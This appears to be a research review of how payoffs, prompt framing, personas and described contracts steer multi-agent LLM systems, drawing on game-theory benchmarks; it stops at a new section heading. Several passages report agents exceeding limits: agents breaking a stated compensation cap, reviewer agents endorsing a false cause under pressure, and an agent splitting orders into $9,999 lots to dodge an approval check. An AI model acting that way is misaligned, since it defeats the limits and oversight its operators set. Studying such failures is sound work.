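# Payoffs and prompt framing as means of steering multi-agent AI, and what follows for governing deployed agents

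## What a deployer can change: payoffs, descriptions and rules

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that act in one environment, where each agent's result depends partly on what the others do. An agent is a large language model with a goal, a prompt and some means of acting, usually software tools that place orders, send messages or move money. The deployer is the person or organisation that configures and runs the agents. Deployers mostly use models that someone else trained, but they decide what each agent stands to gain or lose (its payoffs) and how to describe the situation to it (the framing). Either decision may change what the group does. Researchers have studied the size and predictability of these effects mostly in small, simplified games, so the subject uses terms from game theory.

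Suppose two manufacturers need the same sensor from a supplier with limited output. Both buy through a purchasing platform whose operator runs one agent for each firm. Every month, each agent either orders what its firm needs or orders double and stockpiles the extra.

The operator can intervene in several places. The most obvious is the system prompt, the standing text that the model receives before any task, which can present the monthly order as routine restocking or as a race against a competitor. The prompt may also assign a persona, meaning a role or disposition such as "loyal long-term partner" or "ruthless negotiator". It may state payoffs, for example that an agent loses ten budget points when its firm's production line stops. Whether anybody then deducts the ten points is a separate decision, which the operator makes in the platform's accounting software. Finally there are deployment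 rules: how to divide the sensors when orders exceed supply, whether the agents can see each other's orders, which of them loses budget when both lines stop. Models, prompts, personas, payoffs, rules and tools together make up the configuration. (If each firm ran its own agent, each would control one prompt and none of the shared rules.)

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, give a similar list in formal terms. Before the agents start, the designer fixes their roles, a utility function for each, an objective for the whole system, who may message whom, and what each agent knows at the start. Economists call designing such rules mechanism design, and Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, treat the builder of a multi-agent system as a mechanism designer. They split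 a mechanism into a decision rule, which limits what can happen, and a transfer rule, which assigns rewards and penalties. A hard cap on order size is a decision rule, and it binds an agent even if the prompt never mentions it. By contrast, a charge for excess stock, which is a transfer rule, changes the agent's orders only if the agent takes the charge into account.

### The purchasing problem as a game

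*Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definition of a game, which consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff function for each player that assigns a number to every combination of strategies. For the two purchasing agents, suppose the numbers are budget points lost in a month. An agent cooperates if it chooses what is better for the pair (ordering only what the firm needs) and defects if it chooses what is better for itself at the pair's expense (stockpiling).

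| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A loses 2, B loses 2 | A loses 10, B loses 0 |
| **A defects** | A loses 0, B loses 10 | A loses 6, B loses 6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B cooperates, A loses 2 points by cooperating and nothing by defecting. If B defects, A loses 10 by cooperating and 6 by defecting. A loses less by defecting in both cases, so defection is A's dominant action, the better choice whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both stockpile and lose 6 each, when they could have lost 2 each by cooperating.

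Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium, the only set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. An agent that went back to modest orders on its own would lose 10 instead of 6. Under mutual cooperation, an agent that defects alone saves 2 points, a saving that Hao and colleagues call the deviation gain. A deployer has to reduce this gain to zero for cooperation to hold among agents that look after their own payoffs.

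Social welfare is the sum of all agents' payoffs. It is −4 if both agents cooperate, −10 if one exploits the other and −12 if both defect, so mutual defection, the equilibrium, has the lowest welfare. A deployer who considered only the worse-off agent's payoff would instead rank exploitation last, because the exploited agent loses 10. Multiplying every penalty by the same positive number changes neither ranking.

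Three other games recur in the experiments.

- **Stag Hunt.** Mutual cooperation is the best outcome for everyone, but an agent that cooperates alone does worst of all. There are two equilibria in which both make the same choice, and which one the agents reach depends on whether each expects the other to cooperate.
- **Chicken.** Mutual defection is the worst outcome for both, so the best reply to an opponent who will defect is to give way. Each agent would rather be the one that does not, and in the two equilibria without randomising exactly one of them yields.
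- **Public goods game.** Each member of a group decides how much to pay into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among all members, payers or not. When the multiplier is above one but below the number of members, every unit paid in raises the group's total and still returns less than a unit to the payer, so paying nothing is dominant.

All of this describes what a player who maximises its payoffs would do. Whether language models behave this way has to be tested by experiment, and the arguments for steering them by payoffs depend on the result. Rauba and colleagues, for instance, borrow from microeconomics the assumption that agents maximise utility, and their remedies depend on how well that assumption holds.

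### Why a group of sound agents can fail

Each purchasing agent in the table serves its own firm faithfully, and a test of either one alone would find no fault. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses situations like this to argue for treating multi-agent risk separately, because aligning each agent with its own principal does not prevent conflict when the principals' interests diverge. The paper sorts failures by the agents' objectives. Miscoordination is failure among agents with the same objectives. Conflict, in the paper's broad sense, is any outcome among agents with partly different objectives in which some agent could have done better without making the others worse off, which includes mutual stockpiling. Collusion is cooperation that the rest of us do not want, as when sellers keep prices up together. Cooperation that raises the sum of the agents'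 payoffs can therefore still be harmful, because that sum leaves out the customers.

One of their own experiments shows miscoordination clearly. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American convention of pulling right for an emergency vehicle and another on the Indian convention of pulling left. Two unspecialised models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the specialised pair failed in 31 of 40. Either specialist would have done fine with models trained on the same convention. As an example of conflict, they cite GovSim, a 2024 benchmark in which agents draw on a shared fishery, pasture or pollution allowance. Even the strongest of 15 models kept the resource from collapse only 54% of the time. Both results come from models several generations old, so the exact rates should not be applied to current ones. The structure of the problem remains, however, because better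 reasoning does not by itself remove a dominant action.

Agents can work against each other even when one organisation controls them all. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) looks only at systems of this kind, and gives a constructed example of a retailer with two agents. One has the target of keeping products in stock, the other of keeping cash out of unsold inventory. The stock agent orders more, the cash agent delays the orders, and the stock agent responds by marking everything "critical". The cash agent then demands the finance chief's approval for anything above $10,000, so the stock agent splits its purchases into lots of $9,999. Both agents hit their targets, but the retailer loses its bulk discounts. A deployer could easily write the same conflict into two prompts.

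In *SoK*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) survey 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems. They accept that safe agents can fail together, but warn that a failure in a multi-agent setting is easily mistaken for one caused by interaction. They ask for counterfactuals, which in the purchasing case would mean running a single agent that orders for both firms. If that agent also stockpiles, the dilemma is not the cause.

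### Three things that go by the name of payoff

Writers on this subject use "payoff", "reward" and "incentive" for at least three things. A stated payoff is a number or phrase in the prompt. An enforced payoff is a consequence that actually follows, such as a smaller budget next month. A training reward is a number that an algorithm uses to adjust the model's weights, and it may never appear as text in the model's input. Training is normally over by the time a deployer rents a model, so the deployer can change only the prompt and the consequences.

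The same formula can describe different interventions. Hao and colleagues write a regulated reward as the original reward minus λ times a measure of misconduct, where λ is a positive number that sets the weight of the penalty. A developer can compute this reward during training, an operator can deduct the penalty from an account, and anyone can type the formula into a prompt. Their survey discusses fine-tuning, verbal feedback and self-criticism under the single heading of payoffs. That is reasonable for a taxonomy, but a result about one of these methods is weak evidence about the others.

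A stated limit that the software does not enforce can be very weak. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated a customer-service department in which five agents deal in turn with one customer who wants compensation. Each agent may approve up to $20 without asking. Company policy caps the customer's total at $40 a quarter, and the agents have a tool for looking up earlier payments, but the software does not block payments that break the cap. The agents broke it in 47 of 60 runs, although every payment was within the individual limit. In one run, the customer had already received $40. The billing agent read that total and paid $10 more, and the service-recovery agent then read $50 and paid another $15. Ignorance of the rule cannot explain that run. When the experimenters pressed the agents harder to meet performance targets, the agents made larger payments and checked the history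 less often, so the stated targets affected their behaviour even though the stated cap did not restrain it.

Huang and colleagues similarly report that, in simulated markets and queues, warnings against collusion or unfairness were often not enough when the forbidden strategy was still rewarded and nothing in the environment prevented it.

The opposite case, a consequence that the prompt leaves out, is less discussed. If the platform silently deducts points for stockpiling, the deduction can affect only the orders after the agent's first, and only if the balance appears in what the model reads.

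### Why the two levers are hard to pull separately

Incentives usually reach a deployed language model as text, which complicates nearly every experiment in the field. Suppose the platform's operator introduces a fine of 5 points for each stockpiling order and collects it. Defecting now loses 5 points against a cooperator and 11 against a defector, while cooperating loses 2 and 10, so cooperation has become dominant. But the operator announced the fine by adding a sentence to the prompt, probably with a word like "fine" or "violation" in it. If the agents then order less, they may have responded to the new payoffs, or they may have reacted to words that suggest wrongdoing, in which case a fine of half a point would have had the same effect.

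Framing can also change the payoffs a model perceives. Framing means changing the description of a decision (its story, labels, order or visible numbers) while leaving the actions and their consequences the same. But if a prompt calls the larger order "hoarding", a model may reasonably infer that somebody will disapprove, which is a consequence missing from the payoff table. Only hard limits avoid this problem, because a tool that rejects oversized orders works however the model interprets it.

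One can still try to separate the effects of payoffs and descriptions by varying each while holding the other fixed. Ma and colleagues did this on a small scale in another simulation, in which a colleague blames a service outage on an outside vendor although the incident records point to an internal cause. A reviewing agent can consult those records before it publishes its finding. The experimenters varied the colleague's title (vice-president or engineer) separately from the colleague's actual power over the reviewer. Reviewers published a wrong cause in 13 of 24 runs when the colleague had power over them and in 7 of 24 when the colleague did not. The title made little difference, with 9 of 24 for the vice-president and 11 of 24 for the engineer. Reviewers seem to have responded to the colleague's power and not to the title, but the gap for power could be chance (p = 0.07), and 48 runs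 are too few to rule out a modest effect of titles. The reviewers also learned of the colleague's power only by reading about it, so the experiment did not fully separate payoffs from descriptions.

### What would count as steering

Language models produce their output partly by random sampling, so the same configuration can end differently from one run to the next. Steering therefore has to mean changing the distribution of joint outcomes, which is how often both agents cooperate, both defect, or one exploits the other. Individual cooperation rates do not determine this distribution. Suppose each purchasing agent cooperates half the time. The pair loses an average of 8 points a month if their choices always match, 9 if they choose independently, and 10 if they always choose opposite actions.

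For a payoff or a framing to be usable as a lever, it should pass three tests:

1. It has an effect, one that stands out from the variation between runs.
2. The effect has a predictable direction, so that the deployer knows beforehand whether a change will help or harm.
3. The effect survives a change of model and of context.

A lever can pass the first two tests and fail the third. In the main version of the outage experiment, Ma and colleagues compared an intern with a vice-president who held power over the reviewer. Reviewers endorsed the false story about the vendor in 1.7% of 120 runs when it came from the intern and in 20% of 120 runs when it came from the vice-president. The effect was clear and in the expected direction, but it varied widely between models: four of the ten never endorsed the vice-president's story, and one did so in 8 of 12 runs. A deployer who had read only the average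 would be wrong about most of these models. Picking a model that did well in another workflow doesn't help much either, because the ranking of models in one of the five simulated workflows only weakly predicted their ranking in another (the average rank correlation was 0.36).

Context is harder to test than the choice of model. Reid and colleagues ask whether an agent that is greedy in a stylised prisoner's dilemma will also be greedy in a complicated negotiation over real resources, but leave the question open. Incentives are unusually easy to see in a game with four outcomes and a printed table. Agents on a real purchasing platform would have to infer their incentives from order histories, delivery dates and a few lines of instruction, so an intervention that works in the game may have no effect there.

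## Stories, visible numbers and institutions described in the prompt

Framing changes the wording of a prompt but leaves the available actions and their consequences unchanged. Changing the consequences would create a new incentive. When several agents are involved, the new wording must also not give a careful reader reason to think differently about the other agents. If it does, the deployer has supplied information, which may be true or false.

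*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) contains a nearly pure case of framing. Two prompts describe one prisoner's dilemma of ten rounds, with 3 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one player defects. Both set the goal of maximising total points. In the plain version the actions are "Cooperate" and "Defect", while the moralised version offers a choice between cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person "for personal gain". Every score stays the same. (Even here "exploit" may hint at disapproval, as "hoarding" would on the purchasing platform.)

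### Is "partner" a description or evidence?

Most prompts are less clean than that. Suppose the operator of the purchasing platform replaces "your competitor" with "your partner" in both agents' prompts. The firms have not changed, and both words may be accurate, since companies that compete for customers often share suppliers. But a reader could infer from "partner" that the other side will place modest orders, or that the firms will still be dealing with each other next year, when either may remember the other's stockpiling.

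Whether an agent's belief about the other agent should affect its choice depends on the game. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026), a proposed benchmark, uses a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 5, mutual defection 3, defecting alone 10 and cooperating alone 2. If the other agent cooperates with probability p, cooperating pays 2 + 3p on average and defecting pays 3 + 7p, which is more for every p. An agent that cares only about its own points should therefore defect whether or not the prompt calls the other agent a "partner". In the same paper's Stag Hunt, cooperating pays 2 + 8p on average and defecting 3 + 2p, so cooperating is better when p exceeds one sixth. If the word "partner" raises an agent's estimate of p from 0.1 to 0.3, the agent should switch from defecting to cooperating, and counting that switch as a bias would be a mistake.

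That paper's measure does not make this distinction. The paper defines strategic robustness as an unchanged distribution of actions when the prompt changes but the payoffs do not, and it compares a business story with one about friends sharing. Across three models and four games, the friends story raised cooperation by 30.7 percentage points. The estimate is based on rates reconstructed from published work, with no new runs. The games include Stag Hunt, where friendship is a legitimate reason to expect cooperation, so it is unknown how much of the increase is framing in the strict sense.

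The line also shifts when several agents read the same text. Suppose both purchasing agents run on the same model, and that model orders less after reading "partner". An agent that expects modest orders from the other will then be right. The description may have had no basis when the operator wrote it, but it becomes accurate because both agents have read it.

### Framing in human experiments

The classic framing experiment has no second player, so its wording can't give participants clues about how someone else is likely to behave. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice*, asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600. Of 152 respondents, 72% preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the same outcomes were described as deaths, the majority preferred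 the gamble. This was a problem for the theory of rational choice, because a person with fixed preferences over outcomes would have chosen the same programme both times.

Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004), in *The Name of the Game*, changed only the title of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. American college students in one experiment, and Israeli pilots and their instructors in another, played either the "Wall Street Game" or the "Community Game". People cooperated more under the community label. The label affected choices far more than people who tried to predict them had expected, and players' reputations did not predict who would cooperate. But everyone in a game saw the same title, so players could also use it to judge what the other would do, and in a repeated game that expectation can justify cooperating. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that labels matter, but weaker evidence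 that people respond to them irrationally.

### GT-HarmBench: six games told as stories

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of these effects on language models. The researchers began with 1,612 entries from the MIT AI Risk Repository. GPT-5.1 picked out 604 that involve strategic interaction between several parties, matched them to six two-player games with two actions per player, and wrote a story for every match. It then graded the 1,816 stories for realism and correct game structure, and the researchers kept the 1,535 that passed.

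The prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt have already appeared. In the Coordination game the players only need to choose the same option. In Battle of the Sexes they also want to match, but each prefers a different option. No Conflict, in which one action is best for everybody, serves as a sanity check.

Each story is about 300 words long and ranks the outcomes without numbers. In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must either accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or accelerate, and a rival state faces the same choice. Both states do worse if both accelerate than if both accept limits, but a state that accepts limits alone does worst. Claude 4.5 Opus chose the limits and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate. The researchers asked each model separately for each side's choice and combined the answers, so in the main results each model plays against itself. They counted a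 joint choice as socially optimal if it maximised the sum of the numerical payoffs, which GPT-5.1 had assigned and the models did not see.

On average the 15 models reached the socially optimal outcome in 61% of scenarios.

| Game | Scenarios | Socially optimal, story only | Change with bare payoff table (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 490 | 47% | −47 |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% | +2 |
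| Stag Hunt | 317 | 57% | −11 |
| Coordination | 180 | 80% | +18 |
| Battle of the Sexes | 141 | 47% | −23 |
| No Conflict | 28 | 100% | −7 |

(The last column covers 14 models, because the provider had withdrawn Gemini 3 Pro.)

Overall scores ran from 33% for Qwen3 30B to 87% for Claude 4.5 Opus, and the models differed most in the prisoner's dilemma stories. Both sides cooperated in 98% of these scenarios with Claude 4.5 Opus, 8% with DeepSeek V3.2 and 2% with Grok 4.1 Fast. General capability did not predict the ranking in any simple way. Sampling noise does not explain the differences either. When the researchers ran 13 of the models five more times on 278 scenarios, a model's overall score had a standard deviation of 1.6 points, and 92% of individual answers matched the most common answer for that scenario.

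The 61% figure is less reliable than the ranking of models. Chicken often has a near-tie between mutual cooperation and one side giving way, so which outcome counts as "optimal" there depends on the exact payoffs GPT-5.1 chose. When Cobben and colleagues redrew the payoffs at random, keeping their order, scores fell by 8 points on average, entirely because of Chicken, while the ranking barely changed. Accuracy was also lower when different models played each other, averaging 57% in cross-play against 63% in self-play (on scenarios with usable answers from both sides). It fell most for the most cooperative models, because a cooperator that meets a defector no longer reaches mutual cooperation. The models were giving advice on a single decision, so the results are weak evidence about agents that act repeatedly and see what happens.

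### Adding the numbers, then removing the story

Cobben and colleagues next added explicit payoffs to the stories. In the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, the share of joint choices that form a Nash equilibrium rose by 7.7 percentage points, and the share that maximise welfare fell by 10.6 points. A payoff-maximising agent hardly needed the numbers, since the ranking of the four outcomes was already clear from the story, and that ranking is enough to make defection dominant in the prisoner's dilemma. If anything, the numbers strengthen the case for cooperating in that game, because they show that mutual cooperation has the highest total payoff in all 490 scenarios, which the ranking alone does not establish.

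The effect differed between models, which the averages do not show. The GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B made welfare-maximising choices 15 to 30 points less often. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed, and Grok 4.1 Fast made such choices more often. A deployer who adds a payoff table to the prompt to clarify the stakes may therefore reduce cooperation, depending on the model.

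Removing the story altogether had a far larger effect. With only the payoff table and the labels "Action A" and "Action B", the models' mean Nash accuracy in the prisoner's dilemma was 0.912, so both sides defected in about nine games out of ten. Claude 4.5 Opus went from 98% mutual cooperation to none. It looked the same as Grok 4.1 Fast on bare tables, although the two were 96 points apart on the stories. GPT-4o kept more of its cooperation than the others, falling from 79% to 29%.

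The effect of bare tables varied by game. Coordination improved, perhaps because "Action A" is an obvious choice for both sides, and Chicken barely changed on average. The loss in No Conflict comes from one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, which failed every game. The claim that abstract games make models selfish therefore holds for the prisoner's dilemma but shouldn't be extended much beyond it.

The models' written reasoning fits the idea that numbers draw a model's attention to its own score. Cobben and colleagues had another model classify 12,255 reasoning traces from four models on the original benchmark. Arguments about maximising one's own payoff were 27 percentage points less common in traces that led to optimal outcomes, and arguments about total welfare were 21 points more common. This is only a correlation, and a model that was already going to defect would presumably write about its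 own payoff anyway.

### Which story, and who else has read it

Earlier work had shown that the content of a story matters as well as its presence. Robinson and Burden (2025), in *Framing the Game*, used a Llama model to write prisoner's dilemmas about ten topics, set in real or imaginary worlds, between allies, enemies or neutral parties. They produced 100 stories for every combination and gave them to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o cooperated with allies in 72% of cases, with neutral parties in 61% and with enemies in 44%. Llama's range was narrower, from 54% to 40%. In the prompt, they asked the models to ignore future consequences, which should have removed one reason to favour allies.

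Averages over many stories can hide large differences between them. GPT-4o cooperated 59% of the time in both real and imaginary worlds, but among allies in fifth-century politics, its cooperation fell from 98% in real-world stories to 37% in imaginary ones. The other two models showed similar drops. A simple classifier given only the topic, world, relationship and order of options still predicted between 70% and 74% of the choices correctly. The models' choices varied just as much when their reasoning mentioned a prisoner's dilemma by name.

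One weakness is that the Llama model wrote each story from scratch, so a story about allies may describe slightly different consequences from one about enemies. Some of the apparent effect of framing could therefore come from differences in payoffs.

In *The Power of Stories*, Großmann, Ivanova and colleagues kept the game fixed and varied a story unrelated to it. Groups of agents, all running Llama 3.1 70B, played five rounds of a public goods game in which the common pot grew by half before being split equally. The system prompt described each story as one that the agent's mother had read to it every night and that influenced its behaviour. Eight of the stories, such as the folktale of the giant turnip, praise cooperation. For comparison, other agents got a nonsense story, no story, or an instruction to maximise their reward.

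When all four agents in a group were given the same cooperative story, the most effective stories brought contributions close to the maximum. The pattern held in groups of 16 and 32. But in groups with mixed stories, agents told to maximise their reward earned the most and those given cooperative stories earned the least. This is unsurprising given the game's payoffs. If each agent starts with ten tokens and three contribute everything while the fourth contributes nothing, each contributor ends the round with 11.25 tokens and the free-rider with 21.25.

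An operator that runs every agent can give them all the same story. If each firm writes its own prompt, a firm that gives its agent a cooperative story may benefit the other firms at its own expense. The experiment used only one model, and Großmann and colleagues do not claim that anything like human priming took place. Their preliminary tests suggest that teamwork words without a plot also raise contributions, though by less than the stories do. The prompt also introduces the stories with an explicit statement that they influence the agent's behaviour, which is close to an instruction.

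### Order and pre-filled values

The order of options does not affect payoffs, but agents can use it to coordinate. Cobben and colleagues tested this in the Coordination game with the payoffs visible. When both sides saw the options in the same order, they matched in about 85% of scenarios, compared with 50% for random choice. Shuffling the order lowered the match rate by 10.5 percentage points on average. The drop was only 3 to 6 points for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but 21 points for Qwen3 30B, and GPT-4o fell to 52%. In a sample reasoning trace, Claude 4.5 Sonnet treated "Alpha" as the natural meeting point because it came first in the alphabet and in the text, which is sensible if the other side has the same list.

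In a prisoner's dilemma, players have no incentive to match each other's choices, so an effect of option order is noise. Robinson and Burden presented every story twice, once with cooperation as option A and once as option B. The swap changed the decision in 15% of cases for Llama and Claude and in 21% for GPT-4o. The models usually cooperated slightly less when cooperation came second.

Forms and tools often contain a number already, and *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) measures how strongly such a default influences a model's choice. In one of its games, four group members each take between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared resource. Each token is worth 2.3 − 0.025X, where X is the group's total. The group does best if each member takes about 11.5, but in equilibrium each takes 18.4. The prompt pre-filled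 a number and added one of four sentences about it. The researchers used the probabilities that seven models gave to each possible answer to calculate how much pre-filling a number raised the probability of that number.

On average the addition was positive for all six defaults, including 26, which Montero-Porras and colleagues chose because no strategic argument favours it. If all four members took 26, the total would be 104, past the point (92) where tokens become worthless. Wording mattered more than the choice of model. Inviting the model to pick any number it preferred weakened the default's effect in both the extraction game and a second game about contributing to a public good. "The system suggests" followed by the number strengthened the effect in the extraction game but not in the contribution game. Because the same model could follow a default under one sentence and ignore it under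 another with nearly the same meaning, the researchers attribute susceptibility to the combination of prompt and model. They had switched off reasoning in the GPT models and asked for an immediate answer, and a model that deliberates first may behave differently.

### Institutions that exist only in the text

Cobben and colleagues also tried to improve the outcomes in their benchmark with five devices from mechanism design. They implemented these only by adding text to the stories, in four styles: conversational, formal, moral, and one that stresses credibility. The action that the text mentions for a party is always that party's part in a good joint outcome, which they define as the one that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their worst payoffs. In 90% of scenarios, this outcome matches the one that the benchmark counts as correct.

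| Mechanism | Substance of the added text | Change in Nash accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Message | The other party intends to take the action | +8 |
| Contract | A binding contract commits the other party to the action | +10 |
| Mediator | A respected mediator recommends the action to you | −2 |
| Penalties | Under a contract between you, you will pay if you fail to take the action | −2 |
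| Payments | The other party will pay you if you take the action | −5 |

All five mechanisms raised the share of socially optimal outcomes above the 62% baseline for the six models tested. The gains ranged from 3 percentage points for contracts to 31 for the mediator. Averaged over the mechanisms, GPT-5 Mini gained 4 points and DeepSeek V3.2 gained 31.

The mediator's success should be discounted somewhat, because its text practically tells the agent what to choose. That is reasonable in the Coordination game, where a real mediator would also help by pointing both sides to the same option. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, a recommendation doesn't change the payoffs, so any gain must come from deference to the mediator or from the hint that somebody considers the action right. A mediator who recommends the harmful action would be an obvious check, but the prompts never include one.

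The contract text tells each agent only what the other party will do. This gives a payoff-maximiser in a prisoner's dilemma no reason to cooperate, so game theory would predict a small gain. In Chicken, the same text raised the share of games in which both sides went straight and crashed from 6% to 38%, and messages raised it to 26%. Each agent read that the other would swerve, and the best reply to an opponent who will certainly swerve is to go straight, so in many games both did.

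The agents crashed because each had read about a contract that bound nobody. If software had enforced the contract, the party under it would have swerved and prevented the crash, so the result does not show that binding contracts cause crashes. A deployer would make the equivalent mistake by telling every agent that the others have agreed to hold back when no part of the system makes them do so.

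A described institution is therefore partly a framing. It adds a claim about the incentives, in this case a false one, without changing the available actions or their actual consequences. The claim is often worded to convey approval or blame (the moral version of the penalty text describes non-compliance as a "breach of trust"), and agents may respond to the claim, the tone or both. The texts describe the payments as "substantial" without naming an amount, so the experiment cannot show whether a larger payment would have a larger effect. A single decision also cannot show whether agents keep complying once they notice that nobody collects the penalties, or whether they look for a way around the terms.

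The changes in Nash accuracy also need careful interpretation, because Cobben and colleagues scored the choices against the original payoffs. If a payment made cooperation the better choice, it would create a new equilibrium in which both agents cooperate, but the score would count their cooperation as a departure from equilibrium play. The 5-point fall under payments therefore does not show that the agents acted against their interests as the prompt described them.

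### Unstable preferences, or sensible reading?

One interpretation of all this is that language models lack stable preferences and a prompt's wording largely determines what they pursue. The competing interpretation is that models have fairly steady dispositions and draw on the text for facts that a payoff table leaves out.

The collapse of cooperation on bare tables is the biggest effect, but it is poor evidence of instability. The weapons story involves members of the public who would suffer from an arms race, whereas the table contains only two players and their scores. An agent that cares about bystanders therefore has a reason to cooperate in the story that it doesn't have with the table. The collapse does rule out the explanation that Claude 4.5 Opus cooperates simply to raise the sum of the two players' payoffs, because it could have done that on the bare table too.

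The effect of adding numbers to the stories is harder to explain as sensible reading. The GPT-5 models cooperated less when the stories included numbers, even though the text still mentioned the bystanders. Perhaps those models took the numbers as a complete account that already allowed for the bystanders. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B evidently did not. It is also difficult to name any fact that a sensible reader would learn from swapped labels in a prisoner's dilemma or a default of 26 tokens.

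A model that reliably cooperates with "allies" may be reasoning about trust, or it may have learned which words tend to occur near which decisions. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to change the wording and the facts separately. Greiche, Rabbany and Puelma Touzel (2026) did this in a small pilot in *A Framework for Context Enrichment and Selective Robustness in LLM Social Agents*. They use "selective robustness" to mean that an agent ignores rewording but responds, in a direction specified beforehand, to relevant changes in its situation.

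Their agent manages emergency supplies for one hospital and decides whether to keep a batch or transfer it to another hospital, with payoffs like those of a prisoner's dilemma. In one version, a shared regional arrangement covers both hospitals' needs, while in the other, each hospital has its own local arrangement. The numerical payoffs are the same in both versions, but the researchers expected more transfers under the regional arrangement. They wrote every prompt in four forms (two prose versions, bullet points and a table) and varied how much background it gave.

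When the background explained how the arrangement applied to the decision, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra both responded strongly to it, and Sol's choices also became steadier across the four forms. That looks like sensible reading, but Terra's choices still depended on the form. In the local version that spelled out the manager's responsibilities, Terra's probability of transferring was 89.9% under one prose wording and at most 0.9% under the other three forms.

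The pilot covers one scenario and two models from the same family. No independent raters checked that the four forms meant the same thing, so Terra may have responded to a difference in meaning that the researchers missed. Still, other work has found similar effects. Greiche and colleagues cite Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, for shifts of up to 76 percentage points in prisoner's dilemma cooperation when the context's format changed but its meaning stayed much the same.

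Each interpretation probably fits some models and some prompts, and the two call for different remedies. If a model uses the prompt as a source of facts, it will do better with an accurate account of who else its decision affects, and a false account will mislead it in ways a deployer could have foreseen, as in Chicken. If a paraphrase can reverse a model's choice, better facts in the prompt will help little, and the operator of the purchasing platform would do better to cap order sizes in software.

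## Assigned roles against stated payoffs

A story describes an agent's situation, while a persona describes the agent itself and often what it values. On the purchasing platform, "the supplier has had a bad quarter" is part of the story. "You are a ruthless negotiator who never leaves stock for a rival" is a persona that assigns both a role and aims.

This makes personas harder to classify than the framings discussed so far. A bare role such as "you are the buyer for firm A" only describes the agent, so it gives a payoff-maximising agent no reason to change its order. The "ruthless" sentence is closer to an instruction about what to want. An agent that follows it also values its rival's shortage, which the payoff table leaves out, so it is no longer playing the game the table describes.

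Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, write the second reading as a formula. In simplified notation, an agent's utility is

m[(1 − a)X + aY] − d|X − Y| + vE

where X is the agent's own earnings, Y the other player's earnings and E the effect on the environment. The weight on money is m, and a is the share of it that goes to the other player's earnings. The agent's dislike of unequal earnings is d, and v is its weight on the environment. A persona, on this view, sets the weights. Only a purely selfish one (m = 1, with the rest at zero) leaves the agent caring about nothing except its own payoff.

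### Failing or obeying?

An agent given a persona and a payoff table may pick the action that suits the persona but earns less. One can call this a failure, because payoffs in game theory are supposed to include everything a player cares about. If the table gives a manufacturer 15 points for polluting, the 15 points already include the effects of its reputation and conscience, and an agent that deducts more for conscience is counting it twice. In practice, a ministry simulating how firms would respond to a subsidy would also learn nothing from agents that choose the green option whatever the subsidy.

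The opposite answer is that the agent did as it was told. The model receives both the payoffs and the persona as text, and it isn't obvious that the numbers should take precedence. A designer who writes "you are an activist pressing for ambitious climate action" but expects the agent to stay at home because campaigning would lower its payoff by two points has given contradictory instructions. Real activists also make personal sacrifices, which is presumably why the designer wanted an activist in the simulation.

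Whether an agent should follow its persona or the stated payoffs depends on what the persona asks for and on whether the prompt also tells the agent to follow the payoffs.

### Four roles and sixteen outcomes

Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, test assigned roles against stated payoffs in a game about environmental policy. An industrialist pollutes or produces cleanly, a government regulates or doesn't, an activist campaigns or waits, and a citizen buys green or buys cheap, which gives 16 possible outcomes. The same model plays all four roles, each in a separate prompt. The game is played once, and no agent sees the others' choices.

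The researchers built 53 scenarios. In 41 of them the all-green outcome is a Nash equilibrium and the all-harmful one is not, and in the other 12 it is the reverse. They varied whether the agents had personas and whether they saw the payoff table or had to infer their incentives from the story. They ran every combination five times on Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. (The numbers are billions of parameters, so these are small models.)

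One of the 12 scenarios that favour the harmful option is a debt crisis. The industrialist gets 15 points for polluting when the other three also take the harmful option. Regulation reduces this by 3 points, a campaign by 1.5 and green consumers by 1, so polluting still earns 9.5 when all three resist. Clean production never earns more than 3. Polluting is the industrialist's dominant action, with an advantage that ranges from 6.5 points when all three resist to 15.5 when none does. An industrialist that also cared about the environment could still reasonably choose clean production, but only if it valued the environmental benefit at more than that advantage.

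Manoranjan and Gaikwad call the harmful outcome a "Tragedy of the Commons", but the name doesn't quite fit this industrialist. The industrialist gets 15 in the all-harmful outcome and 3 in the all-green one, so it has nothing to gain from mutual restraint, unlike a player in a prisoner's dilemma. Whether the four players would gain as a group depends on the other three players' payoffs.

### What the agents did

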